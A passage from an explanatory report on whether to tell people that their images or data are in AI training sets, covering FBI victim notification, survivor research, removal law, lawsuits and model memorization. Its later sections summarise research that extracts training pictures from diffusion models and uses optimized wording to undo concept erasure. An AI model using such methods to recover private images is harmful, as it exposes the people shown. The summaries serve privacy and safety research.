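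Security researchers have nevertheless accepted a duty to victims they merely discovered. In 2009 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent ten days in control of Torpig, a network of infected computers that stole people's bank details. One of the team's principles was to collect enough information to help notify and protect the victims, and it worked with internet providers and the FBI to do this.

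In *Feeling fixes* (2022), Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin describe facing this question when they audited the HRT Transgender Dataset, which contained more than a million images of 38 people. A laboratory at the University of North Carolina Wilmington had taken the images from YouTube videos in which transgender people recorded a year or more of hormone therapy, often to help others considering it. The laboratory wanted face-recognition systems to identify people whose faces had changed. The university's ethics board had no record of the project, which the university had treated as raising no human-protection concerns.

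The laboratory's leader had told journalists that the team tried to notify the people in the videos, though only as a courtesy, and had stopped sharing the dataset in 2014. Keyes and Austin obtained about 90 emails through public-records law and found no sign that anyone had contacted the people shown, but did find complaints from some who had not been told. The laboratory had approved all 16 recorded requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and was still granting access after 2014. In April 2021 the full videos were still available online without a password.

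Keyes and Austin had collected none of this data. Under what they call an ethic of volunteerism, people owe only what they have taken on, so the two auditors owed the people in the videos nothing. They rejected that view because it excuses leaving a known injustice uncorrected. They preferred an ethic of care, under which a person who is specially placed to meet someone's need must meet it. Their example is a passer-by who can swim and sees a child drowning. The passer-by did not cause the danger but should still help, because the child badly needs it and the risk is small.

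They accept that finding someone's data in a dataset is different from seeing someone drown. But the comparison still makes clear that finders have a duty when they have noticed the problem, can reach the person, and can help without undue risk to anyone. By this test, Stanford's team had no duty to the people in the LAION-5B matches, because it could not identify them. Human Rights Watch had a strong reason to write at least to the two Australian boys' preschool. The CommonPool auditors were well placed to write to the people they had matched, although the need was much greater for people whose résumés included a passport number than for those whose résumés gave only a job history.

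Keyes and Austin decided to tell people. They worked from links almost a decade old, some to videos that were now private or deleted, and recovered 29 videos with their creators' profiles. In 17 cases they found a name, an email address or another social media account. They emailed seven people, explaining who they were, why they had done the audit and that the recipient was in the dataset, which was supposedly no longer available. They also answered the questions they expected people to ask and offered to say more.

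None of the seven replied. The addresses may have been dead, the messages may have looked suspicious, or the recipients may have read them and wanted nothing further. With so few people, their silence doesn't show whether the message was unwelcome or worth sending. The search also required the auditors to watch people's intimate videos uninvited, and they were uneasy at how much they could find. An email about a transgender dataset could also reveal the recipient's history to anyone else who reads their messages. The auditors are trans themselves, which probably made them more alert to this risk than most people who find such data would be.

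Those who collected the data have the stronger duty to tell people. They chose to take the pictures, they benefited from them, and they were often best placed to keep the names and addresses. If auditors had to trace everyone they found, some would stop looking, and nobody would learn anything. But the Wilmington laboratory said it had tried to tell people, and there was no sign of this in the surviving emails. A finder who relies on the collector to tell people should therefore check that it has. If it has not, and the finder has a name, a working address and something the person urgently needs to know, the finder should write to them.

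## What does being told do to people?

Nobody appears to have measured how people react to learning that their picture is in an AI training set. Keyes and Austin emailed seven people, and none replied. The nearest evidence comes from police, prosecutors and victim services, who sometimes have to tell people that images of their abuse have turned up again, that a laboratory has finally tested their rape kit, or that someone filmed them while they were unconscious. They worry about retraumatization, the distress of facing past abuse again, and some have changed their procedures because of it.

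### How the FBI notifies victims

The FBI has the fullest programme of this kind, for people shown in CSAM. It is called the Child Exploitation Notification Program, formerly Child Pornography Victim Assistance. Federal officials have a legal duty to notify crime victims, and the programme also helps other agencies do this, including postal inspectors and the military police. In 2019 the FBI had about 170 victim specialists in its field offices to deal with families, supported by about ten analysts at headquarters.

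A family first hears from the FBI when investigators open a case and identify the child. A victim specialist warns the parents or guardian that the images may appear in later cases and makes sure they receive a formal letter. The letter explains how to use the Victim Notification System, a Justice Department website that follows a case from the investigation to the offender's release from prison. The investigators also send the images to NCMEC, which groups the pictures of that child into a "series" and gives it a code or an invented name.

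Suppose that two years later the police seize a stranger's computer and NCMEC recognises the series among the files. NCMEC reports this to the FBI, which looks up the child in a register that holds names, contact details and preferences but no images. The FBI tells the investigators who the victim is and whether the victim wants to hear about new cases. If so, an analyst notifies them. Because one office keeps the details, the family does not have to answer the same questions from several agencies.

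Victims can still receive many notices. In 2019 Michael Keller and Gabriel Dance of The New York Times reported that investigators had found pictures of two sisters in more than 130 cases that year, or about one every two or three days. The FBI lets victims choose whether to be notified. Its *Child Pornography Victims Brochure*, which a web archive saved in 2012, describes a form with one box for notice of all future cases and another for none. Anyone who ticks neither box receives every notice. Victims can change their minds at any time, and those who refuse all notices can still provide a victim impact statement, an account of the harm that judges may consider at sentencing.

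Parents choose whether to receive notices while the child is under 18, but the right to notice then passes to the victim, even if the parents had opted out. According to the brochure, the FBI will talk to the parents before it approaches a victim who has just turned 18. Guidelines that the Department of Justice revised in 2022 encourage staff to contact a non-offending parent before the eighteenth birthday and find out whether the victim knows about the crime. Someone abused in infancy may not know. The April 2025 version of the FBI's *Child Exploitation Notification Program* web page says that adult victims can also name someone else to receive notices for them, and warns that the number of notices "can be overwhelming".

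### The wait for a second notice

The Justice Department's inspector general found in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Notify Victims* that the programme worked quite differently from this description. Families generally received the first letter, but the FBI then sent no more notices until NCMEC had classed the child's series as "actively traded".

The FBI believed NCMEC's "actively traded" label meant that the images in a series had appeared in at least five investigations. NCMEC actually applied the label after five separate tipline reports or reviews of seized files. NCMEC officials said they had devised it for internal statistics and never intended anyone else to use it. In September 2020, NCMEC's records listed 8,693 child victims in series from federal cases, but only 841 of them were in actively traded series. The other 7,852 may have received a first letter,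 but the FBI would not have told them about a second, third or fourth case. Neither the FBI nor the inspector general could work out how many people had missed a notice this way.

The FBI also delayed the preference form. The brochure says the specialist asks for it at the first contact, but the FBI waited until the images were actively traded. Officials said they left the form out of the first notification to minimise victims' trauma.

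That concern is reasonable. A mother who has just learned that someone abused her child is in no state to decide whether she wants to hear about strangers who may download the pictures years later. But it justifies a delay of some months, and under the FBI's rule she could never be asked. Officials had a more practical reason for the five-case threshold itself. They wanted to concentrate the programme's efforts on the most widely traded images.

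The inspector general answered that the law sets no minimum number of crimes before a victim has rights. People whom the FBI didn't notify might lose the chance to make a statement, obtain restitution, receive support or reconsider their preferences. Since 2018, federal courts have had to order at least $3,000 in restitution from each person convicted of trafficking in the images, which includes possessing them. Victims who have never heard of a case can hardly ask for restitution from the defendant.

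Even people above the threshold often received no notice. In June 2019 the FBI's list of actively traded series covered 1,857 victims, whose forms had the following status:

| State of the preference form | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 747 | 40% |
| No first form on file | 1,011 | 54% |
| Needs updating | 94 | 5% |
| In series where some victims needed a first form and others an update | 5 | under 1% |

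The 1,011 people in the second row did not necessarily refuse. Some may have received a form and put it aside, while others may never have been sent one, and the records didn't reliably separate the two groups. In November 2011 the FBI asked a specialist to obtain a form, which it received in April 2018. For six series, it asked in September 2011 and had recorded nothing further by June 2019.

The FBI also treated silence inconsistently. A family that returned the form without ticking a box would receive every notice, but a family that never returned it would receive none. Many people who never returned the form had therefore "opted out" without making a choice.

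The backlog grew as NCMEC recognised more images. In 2016 the FBI was tracking 886 actively traded series and lacked victim information for 48% of them. By 2019 it was tracking 1,637 and lacked victim information for 64%, according to its annual reports.

A family that hears nothing from the FBI cannot tell whether officials want to spare it or a form has been sitting in a field office for six years. The same doubt applies to any auditor or curator who justifies silence as kindness. To support that claim, they would need a record of whom they decided not to tell and why.

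### Changes since 2021

The FBI accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. It agreed to extend its outreach to every victim whose images had been distributed, to record names and dates of birth before asking for a form, and to merge its scattered records. By March 2021 it had about 13% more victims on file from its own investigations and 15% more from other agencies' investigations. The inspector general marked the recommendations "resolved", meaning that the FBI had agreed to a plan, but would not close them until the FBI proved it had carried the plan out.

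Two years later the Department of Justice's *Survivors, Caretakers, and Access to Survivor Care* described that work as still in progress. The FBI's 2025 web page goes further than the old practice. It says, in line with the inspector general's reading of the law, that federal investigators and prosecutors must notify victims each time they open a case against someone who created, traded, received or possessed the material.

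It is harder to know whether practice has caught up. The FBI's public information had already overstated its efforts once, though the inspector general found no sign that it meant to mislead. In August 2024, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed how the FBI handles allegations of in-person sexual offences against children. It found no evidence that the FBI had provided appropriate services or updates to 36% of the eligible victims. The review covered different cases, but the FBI is also responsible for these notifications.

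### Survivors and images that stay in circulation

The FBI's belief that an early form would add to people's trauma seems to rest on staff experience, as there was little research to consult. According to the Department of Justice, few studies address the trauma of knowing that images of one's abuse circulate endlessly, and no recognised treatment exists for it. NCMEC also calls research on these victims limited but growing.

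For a 2017 report, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection surveyed 150 survivors of recorded child sexual abuse from several countries. About two-thirds said the distribution of the images affected them differently from the abuse itself, because the images are permanent and the distribution never ends. Nearly 70% worried that someone would recognise them, and 30 said this had already happened.

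The second survey, *The complex experience of child pornography survivors* (2018) by Ateret Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, covers 133 adults. Nearly half said the images had caused problems separate from those caused by other parts of the abuse. About half had constantly worried that viewers would think they had taken part willingly, and a similar share had constantly worried that people would recognise them. A third had refused to talk to anyone about the images. But a sizeable number reported none of these reactions, and some described a sense of empowerment connected with the images.

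Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to survivors in general. People who don't know that images of them exist could not have answered the questions, and neither survey was designed to compare survivors who receive notices with those who don't. The answers therefore show that living with the knowledge that such images exist is hard for many people, but not how much a notice adds to the difficulty.

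One court record comes closer to showing the effect of the news itself. In Paroline v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court recounted the history of a survivor who uses the name Amy. She had therapy after the abuse, and by the time she was nine her therapist described her as back to normal. She struggled more in her teens, and the court said her recovery suffered a major blow when she learned, at 17, that people were trading pictures of the abuse online. Knowing also allowed her to claim restitution from the people who had the pictures, and the Supreme Court case arose from one of those claims. Her history alone cannot show whether she would have been better off not knowing, and she might have found out in a worse way.

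Some survivors expect the notices themselves to hurt. Three young plaintiffs who sued Elon Musk's company xAI over AI-made abuse images say in their complaint that lifelong notices will bring "constant waves of extreme stress and anxiety", according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026). They add that trading the police never detect may distress them even more. The complaint argues for damages, but it distinguishes distress at being notified from distress at what the notices report, which would remain if the notices stopped.

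Silence from officials can harm people too. An adoptive parent told the Department of Justice that the family had heard nothing from law enforcement and was surprised to learn that the offender's sentence had been reduced. Offenders sometimes try to find and harass survivors whose images are still circulating, so some people need to know for their own safety. Contact with officials can also lead survivors to one another. Eleven women formed a campaign group, the Phoenix 11, through meetings that C3P and NCMEC organised. In its first statement, the group described its members as having been "alone, isolated, yet exposed to the world".

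According to the department, survivors overwhelmingly report a lack of long-term mental health care from specialists in child sexual exploitation, so a notice may reach someone who has nowhere to turn for help with it. The department also says that abusers deny their victims control, and that survivors suffer further trauma when they feel that services do the same. It believes that having some choice over how they receive support makes victims feel safer and helps their long-term recovery. It cites no study for this, and nobody seems to have tested the idea by comparing survivors who had a choice about notices with survivors who didn't.

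There is better evidence on the milder question of whether asking people about past trauma harms them. *Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies of more than 70,000 research participants and found that such questions cause some immediate distress, especially among people with a history of trauma. The distress is usually not extreme, though, and people generally consider taking part worthwhile. But those participants had agreed to answer questions about things they already knew, whereas a letter about a newly found image arrives without warning and may describe something worse than the person remembers.

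### Telling people about old rape kits

After a sexual assault, American hospitals collect DNA evidence in a rape kit. Victims agree to the examination because they expect the police to have the evidence tested, but for decades many police forces stored the kits untested. *Will you be there for me?*, a study of support from family and friends in reopened rape cases, counts 96 US jurisdictions with large stockpiles, 33 of them entire states. The stockpiles are more common in places with high percentages of Black survivors.

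Detroit found about 11,000 untested sexual assault kits in 2009. Once laboratories began testing them, investigators had to find people who had heard nothing for years, tell them what had happened to their evidence and ask whether they wanted to reopen the case. Rebecca Campbell, a psychologist at Michigan State University, worked with local agencies on a way to do this that would limit distress. Trained investigators approached people in person, and advocates were available to support those they contacted.

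In *Evaluation of a Victim-Centered, Trauma-Informed Victim Notification Protocol*, Campbell, Shaw and Fehler-Cabral (2018) found that 84% of those notified had no strong negative emotional reaction, and about 57% decided to take part in the criminal process again. People who had known their attacker were less likely to agree to take part.

These are the most encouraging figures available on telling victims unwelcome news, but they have limits. The researchers worked from staff notes on each case, not from interviews. A person may stay composed while an investigator is in the room and become very distressed a week later, and the notes might not record that. The figures also leave out people whom the investigators never found. About one person in six reacted badly, even to a visit that specialists had designed to be gentle.

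The 43% who did not take part again matter as much as the 57% who did. Prosecutors lose a witness with each refusal, but for someone deciding whether to notify people at all, the refusals show that many people will hear the news, decline to do anything about it, and not be greatly distressed. Their refusal is not a reason against telling them, because they could only refuse once they knew.

MSUToday's *Listening to Detroit's untested sexual assault kit survivors* (2023) reports that Campbell and her colleague Katie Gregory had finished a three-year study of the notification process, meant to guide the lawyers, police and advocates who have to break the news. According to Michigan State University's *Untested Sexual Assault Kits*, the Detroit recommendations now guide similar work in Kalamazoo County, Michigan, where advocates take part from the start. The advocate can look after the person's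 interests while the investigator thinks about the case.

Houston, which had more than 6,000 untested kits, also set up a telephone line and an email address where people could ask about their cases. This protects anyone who would rather not know. It was workable because people in Houston knew they had given a kit and had heard about the backlog on the local news. Someone whose data is in a training set usually has no such reason to call.

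### People who did not know

The hardest conversations are with people who learn about the images and the crime at the same time. There appear to be no systematic studies of such cases, so the evidence comes from those that became public, which are mostly extreme.

In 2017 police in Manchester, England, seized a phone on which Reynhard Sinaga had stored films of himself raping men he had drugged. Like an auditor who finds such images in a training set, the police then had to work out who the men were. They had an advantage over an auditor because Sinaga had kept belongings and personal details of many of his victims. Most of the men remembered little or nothing and learned what had happened when officers contacted them. The courts convicted Sinaga of crimes against 48 men. A local sexual assault centre that supported them later said that some had struggled to work or study. Police could not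 identify about 70 others, and when the case became public they asked anyone who thought he might be a victim to come forward.

That appeal must have reached men who had stayed at the flat and had never suspected anything. Some of them would have called and learned that they were not in the films, and others could have decided not to call. A public appeal lets people choose whether to find out, but it also worries everyone who fits the description.

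Being told ended a crime that was still being committed against Gisèle Pelicot. French police arrested her husband in 2020 for filming under women's skirts in a shop, and on his devices they found films of men raping her while she was unconscious. For years she had suffered blackouts and feared that she had a brain disease. An officer told her about the films that November. She lost the marriage she thought she had, but she later testified that the police had saved her life. Neither she nor anyone around her could have known beforehand how much she needed to be told.

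Police showed her daughter, who writes as Caroline Darian, photographs of herself asleep that she had not known existed. They could not establish whether anything else had happened to her, and her father denied it. She has spoken publicly about the torment of not knowing. Uncertain news like this can be worse than bad news, because the person can neither dismiss it nor begin to recover from it. Auditors' news will often be uncertain too, since a picture found in a training set seldom shows who took it, what else happened or who has seen it.

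When the victims are very young children, their parents are told first. In 2010 Dutch police informed the parents of dozens of infants and toddlers that a childcare worker in Amsterdam had abused their children and filmed some of the abuse. Researchers set up a long-term study of the families, partly to learn how knowing that such images may persist online affects them. A child who was one year old at the time would not remember the abuse, and the parents have to decide when to tell the child, and how much.

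In the United States, parents have until roughly the child's eighteenth birthday to make that decision, because under the FBI's rule on adulthood an official may then write to the victim directly. Parents sometimes have a reason to tell the child earlier. The adoptive parent who spoke to the Department of Justice said one child had blocked out part of the abuse and was angry with a relative without understanding why, so the parents told her.

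When officials don't have victims' names, they ask victims to come to them. Under Department of Justice guidelines, officials should preferably contact victims individually, but they may use notices on websites, on social media and in the press when a case has hundreds or thousands of victims. The guidelines also suggest working with banks, schools, employers or hospitals to reach people. The FBI has an online form for people whose explicit images were taken from their accounts and posted without permission, but it can only help those who already know or suspect that this has happened to them.

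### How far this carries over to a training set

Being told that images of their abuse are in a training set would cause a survivor much of the same distress as being told that the images were found on a stranger's computer. Either way, they would learn that there are more copies than they knew of and that nobody can recall them all. But a notice from the FBI also comes with a defendant, a court date and a possible payment. A notice about a match in a training set such as LAION-5B would come with none of these unless the match led to a prosecution, so the survivor would have far less to gain from it.

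That makes a standing preference more useful, since only the survivor can say whether the bare fact is worth knowing. Existing forms don't settle this. The FBI's old form covered investigations and court proceedings, and a person may want to hear about a trial where they can speak but not about a list of web links. Clearinghouses and the FBI would have to ask separately about training sets. They should also treat a missing answer as unknown and ask again, because the FBI's experience shows how easily a missing form is treated as a decision that nobody made.

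Such a question would reach only some of the people concerned. The FBI had complete forms for 40% of the victims on its list in 2019, and the list left out everyone whose images were not actively traded. Survivors whom investigators have not identified are not on any list.

The police cases are a poor model for non-consensual images of adults. In Manchester and in France, officers knew who the victims were, could describe the crime with some confidence and had support services to call on. An auditor who finds what looks like a hidden-camera picture has none of these advantages. A lone email from a stranger would give the person the worst part of the news without the support those victims had. The auditor would do better to go to a police force or victim service that can confirm the facts and contact the person. The police may decline to act, but the person would at least not have to rely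 on the auditor's message alone.

None of the studies covers people whose passport, résumé or school photograph is in a training set. The people in the surveys and the rape kit research had survived sexual crimes, and their distress came largely from what had been done to them. Someone who learns that their résumé is in a training set may be annoyed or alarmed, but the news is unlikely to revive an earlier trauma. An auditor who doesn't tell someone about their passport for fear of retraumatizing them is therefore applying a concern about survivors of sexual crimes to a person in a very different situation.

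## What can a person do once the model is trained?

Most people who learn that their picture is in a training set will want it removed. By then there may be copies on a website, on the machines of everyone who downloaded the set and, in some form, inside a trained model. The remedies that are easiest to get affect only the copy on the website.

### Removing the picture and the link

Asking the host to delete the picture is still useful, because a deleted picture is left out of all later downloads of the set. Most of the CommonPool links that Hong and colleagues tried still worked, so deletion would have helped for most pictures.

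A host that wants to keep a picture on its page can block the download tool instead. Of the links that failed, 19% did so because the website had refused the tool permission, and some of those pictures still opened normally in a browser. By default, the tool also obeys a tag that websites can attach to individual pictures to turn crawlers away. At the time of the audit, however, it ignored robots.txt, the file that sets a website's site-wide rules for crawlers, so it would still have downloaded pupils' photographs from a school site that relied on that file alone.

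Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request must say where the image is, so a web address saved by an auditor could help. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the act, and FTC commissioner Mark Meador called enforcing it a "top priority" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

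The removal duty applies to platforms that publish what their users post. It does not require a curator to delete a link or a developer to change a model, and it cannot stop people from making new images. In the U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), senators complained that although platforms may remove images once alerted, AI tools have made such images easy to produce.

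Even if the host deletes the picture, its caption and web address stay in the dataset. The curator can remove both, which matters when the caption contains a name, but can't change older copies that people already have. Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on Common Crawl, so someone who finds a picture in one set may have to write to the curators of both.

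### Deleting copies that others already have

Privacy laws in the EU and some US states let people ask a company to delete their data. But Hong and colleagues point out that a person would have to write to every developer that used the training set, and nobody keeps a list of them. Developers often don't disclose what they trained on.

A developer that receives a request has to find one picture among billions. It can search using the picture itself, but then the person must send it the image they want deleted. The person could send a perceptual code instead, but only if they have software to compute one and the developer uses the same kind of code. Both conditions are unlikely to be met for someone who has just received an unexpected email about a medical photograph.

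### What a model keeps of a picture

Deleting a developer's copy of the data does not change a model already trained on it. How much this matters depends on what the model stored.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that software adds random noise to pictures during training and the model learns to predict the noise so that the software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. The version that researchers tested in 2023 had 890 million adjustable numbers and had learned from 160 million pictures. That is between five and six numbers per picture, far too few to store every picture.

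An image model can store some of its training pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an experiment on the 350,000 pictures with the most near-copies in one model's training set. The researchers had the model generate 500 images from each picture's caption. A model that is inventing pictures produces a different one each time, so they looked for captions that gave at least ten nearly identical images and compared those images with the originals. A strict numerical test identified 94 copies, and checking by eye brought the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried.

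In 58% of the copies, the main subject was a recognizable person. The researchers sent the models' developers an advance copy of the paper and printed only pictures of public figures. They do not list contacting the other people shown among their precautions.

Repetition had a large effect on which pictures could be recovered. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, although the researchers had deliberately searched among repeated pictures. When they instead tried to recover the 10,000 most unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set, they got none.

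How many training pictures can be recovered also depends on the model and the size of its training set. Imagen, a Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most repeated pictures and 3 of 500 unusual ones that appeared only once. Compared with Stable Diffusion, it had over twice as many adjustable numbers, a smaller training set and longer training. From small models trained on a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, the researchers recovered 1,280, or 2.5% of the collection.

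The wording of a caption also affects whether a model reproduces a training picture, because the model has learned to connect captions to pictures. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) cites earlier studies in which this effect was strong. In one of Nasr and colleagues' examples, a public figure's name was enough to retrieve her Wikipedia portrait.

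Lapine's clinical photographs, which have no name attached, are unlikely to reappear in a model's output unless many copies were online. A leaked intimate image that dozens of sites have reposted under the person's name is more likely to reappear.

Newer research has not established how common memorization is in current models. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) used 446 known pairs of pictures and captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Broken Memories* (2026) used 500 captions known to bring back training pictures from versions 1.4 and 1.5, and 219 for version 2.1. These test cases are not estimates of how many pictures the models memorized in total. *Broken Memories* also used a model that others had made to memorize 200 pictures by repeating each one 200 times among 120,000 different pictures during training. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) found few verified examples for the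 newer SDXL, so the researchers induced memorization by training the model further on 51 pairs.

Outsiders can tell even less about commercial models whose training sets are secret. Failing to extract a picture is also weak evidence that it is gone. Hong and colleagues cite work in which further training made Stable Diffusion reproduce training pictures without their captions.

### Filters on a model's output

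A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse certain requests and check each image before showing it to the user. To protect one person, it could compare the model's output with a code for that person's picture. Researchers are also developing methods that detect when a model is about to reproduce a training picture and steer it away from doing so. *Steering Away from Memorization* compares several of these methods.

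None of this removes anything from the model. If outsiders can reach the model only through the company's service, a good filter may still give the person most of the protection they want. But anyone can download an open model and remove the filter. *Leveraging Model Guidance* notes that protections applied during image generation did nothing to weaken its extraction method when the full model was available.

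A filter against copying training pictures also does not stop someone from uploading an ordinary photograph of a person and asking for a sexual version. A model can do this with a photograph that was not in its training data. Removing a child's picture from a training set therefore does not protect the child from such fakes, although taking the picture off the web gives strangers one less photograph to use.

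### Does unlearning remove anything?

Unlearning means altering a trained model to remove the influence of particular training examples. For image generators, researchers have mostly studied concept erasure, which tries to stop a model from producing a whole subject, such as bicycles, a painter's style or nudity, without harming its other abilities. Many methods change the parts of the model that connect words to pictures, so the word "bicycle" may no longer produce a bicycle, but another input still might.

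*M-ErasureBench* (December 2025) compared three methods. The table gives the share of images in which the erased subject still appeared, first with ordinary requests and then with wording that software had optimized to bring the subject back.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Optimized wording |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

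Receler largely withstood such wording because its training had included it, though the subject still appeared in about one image in seven. *EMMA* (2025) tested five methods and found that erased subjects came back when a request only hinted at them. The edited models also struggled to draw harmless things that looked similar, and some showed more gender and ethnic bias than before.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a signal from the original model's internal activity to a model edited to erase a concept, while the edited model was generating images. They changed neither the request nor the model's stored numbers. For four of the five erasure methods they tried on bicycles, a bicycle reappeared in every test image, while random signals of the same kind brought back none. Nudity also often returned, but most artistic styles and copyrighted characters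 did not.

This does not prove that the edited models had kept the erased subjects. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the signal they supplied carried information about the subject, so the model may have rebuilt the bicycle from it. Some images also contained only textures or parts of the subject.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that recognize pictures instead of generating them. They applied 12 unlearning methods and then restored selected internal features. One method had cut a model's recognition of birds to zero, but restoring the features brought it back to 100%. Most methods had only suppressed what the model knew. Only one method, which wipes and retrains whole layers of the network, held up in every test, though a few others allowed only limited recovery.

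Restoration also worked on a model that the researchers had retrained without any bird pictures, because they had started from a pretrained model that had already learned about birds.

Removing one photograph is a narrower task than either study tested. A model can learn what birds look like without storing any particular picture of one, and Jang and colleagues leave the unlearning of single images to future research. But their results show that a model no longer producing something does not prove the developer has removed it. If a developer says its model has "unlearned" a picture, the person who asked for its removal can reasonably ask how the developer checked.

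### Training again, or withdrawing the model

Training a new model from scratch without the picture certainly removes its influence. Jang and colleagues note that this is often too expensive, and Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training one large image model in the millions of dollars. A developer is unlikely to spend that much on one person's request. But developers train new models anyway, and if someone has told them about the picture, leaving it out of the next model costs very little.

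Users may not switch to the cleaner model, though. Stability AI said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained, and one called the filtering censorship. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report, cites research that found version 2 much less popular than the Stability models before and after it.

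A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone. It can't do this with an open model, because people have the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, on their own computers. For example, the company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, calling this the planned retirement of old research models. By then many people had the file, and others put copies back online. *Broken Memories* still used the model in 2026.

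Runway could not recall those copies. The model runs without contacting the company, which has no list of the people who downloaded it and cannot see what they make with it. Some users have built new models from it. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* tested one of these, Realistic Vision, and other models for stored training pictures. In his 2023 audit, Thiel made recommendations for altering existing models and for the sites that host them. Sites that follow such advice make a model harder for casual users to find, but this does not affect anyone who already has it.

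### Can anyone force a developer to delete a model?

Regulators can sometimes make a company delete a trained model. The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in a case about Facebook data that Cambridge Analytica had wrongly obtained, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Its order against Everalbum, finalized in May 2021, is closer to the problem of training sets. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and, within 90 days, any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with the wrongly obtained user data.

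Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants have since tried to apply it more widely.

In a more recent case, the FTC did not require anyone to delete photographs or models. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement that forbids the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given another company nearly three million user photographs, along with location data, without telling users or restricting what the company could do with them. OkCupid's founders had invested in that company. Hughes and Whitford report that, on the day the settlement was announced, Meador said people see such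 deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available.

The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, a face-recognition company that had asked OkCupid for the photos in 2014. Although the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, the company certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. It later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, but did not say how long it had used the models.

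This took 12 years. The FTC began investigating only after a New York Times article in 2019, and the settlement does not require OkCupid to notify the people in the photographs. Someone who used the site in 2014 may have read about the case without being able to tell whether their pictures were among the three million.

Both cases involved companies that, according to the FTC, had misled their own users. A curator that scrapes the open web has made no promises to the people in the pictures, so the FTC would probably need different grounds to act against it. European regulators have broader powers. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that these regulators could order a developer to erase a dataset or even a model. It also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. Extraction experiments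 may therefore help to decide whether someone's right to erasure extends to the model.

### The lawsuits of 2026

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of childhood abuse sued xAI in federal court in San Jose under the name Jane Doe 1. She alleges that the company trained its chatbot, Grok, on images of her abuse and then on images that Grok had made (Daily Journal, *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, 2026). She wants to represent a class that could include thousands of people.

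AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that the victim is claiming damages from xAI under Masha's Law, which entitles victims of federal child pornography offences to at least $150,000 per violation. She also wants the court to order the destruction of any illegal material the company holds. She says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated images of her. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to AFP's request for comment.

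CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* (2026) describes indirect evidence for the training claim. The survivor says that images of her have appeared on xAI's service, and that its terms allow it to train on anything people post on the social network X. She infers that Grok probably learned from illegal images posted there. That is possible, but an AI-made image of her would not prove it, because Grok can also alter a picture that a user uploads. Only xAI's records are likely to settle the question, and a court, unlike a private letter, can force the company to hand them over.

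The FBI's notification programme still alerts her when images of her surface. Her claim depends on her knowing that they are still circulating, which she might not have known without the notices.

In the other case, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in 2026 and amended their complaint that July to add two plaintiffs and a new defendant, Stability AI. The plaintiffs say that people they knew used AI tools to turn ordinary photographs of them as minors into CSAM. They link Stability AI to the three original plaintiffs through an app that relied on its models. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing them, says that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset "known to contain CSAM" and later relaxed its restrictions because a stricter version was unpopular. Stability AI told NPR that it has strong safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically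 wrong".

Thiel's audit found CSAM in LAION-5B, and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of that dataset. The plaintiffs' account of what Stability AI knew at the time is an allegation. Thiel published his count in December 2023, more than a year after the early versions of Stable Diffusion came out, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence of what the company knew.

The proposed classes cover people in the United States whose real childhood pictures were used to make sexual images with Grok or with apps built on Stability AI's models. They do not include people whose pictures were only in a training set, so even a complete win for the plaintiffs would not automatically give anything to a child whose school photograph is in LAION-5B.

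### Is it pointless to tell people if nothing can be undone?

For most finds, removal isn't the only useful thing a person can do, so a notice may still help even though nobody can retrieve every copy of a picture or reliably take it out of an open model. The argument for silence is that a notice may only give people something to worry about. Medical researchers' test of whether a finding can be acted on seems to support this argument, but only if removal is the only action that counts.

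| Find | What the person or family can do once they know |
|---|---|
| Passport, driving licence or payment card | Cancel and replace it; watch for accounts opened in their name |
| Résumé | Take down old copies; warn referees or relatives whose details it contains |
| Child's photograph with a name or place | Ask the school or website to delete it; reconsider what they share |
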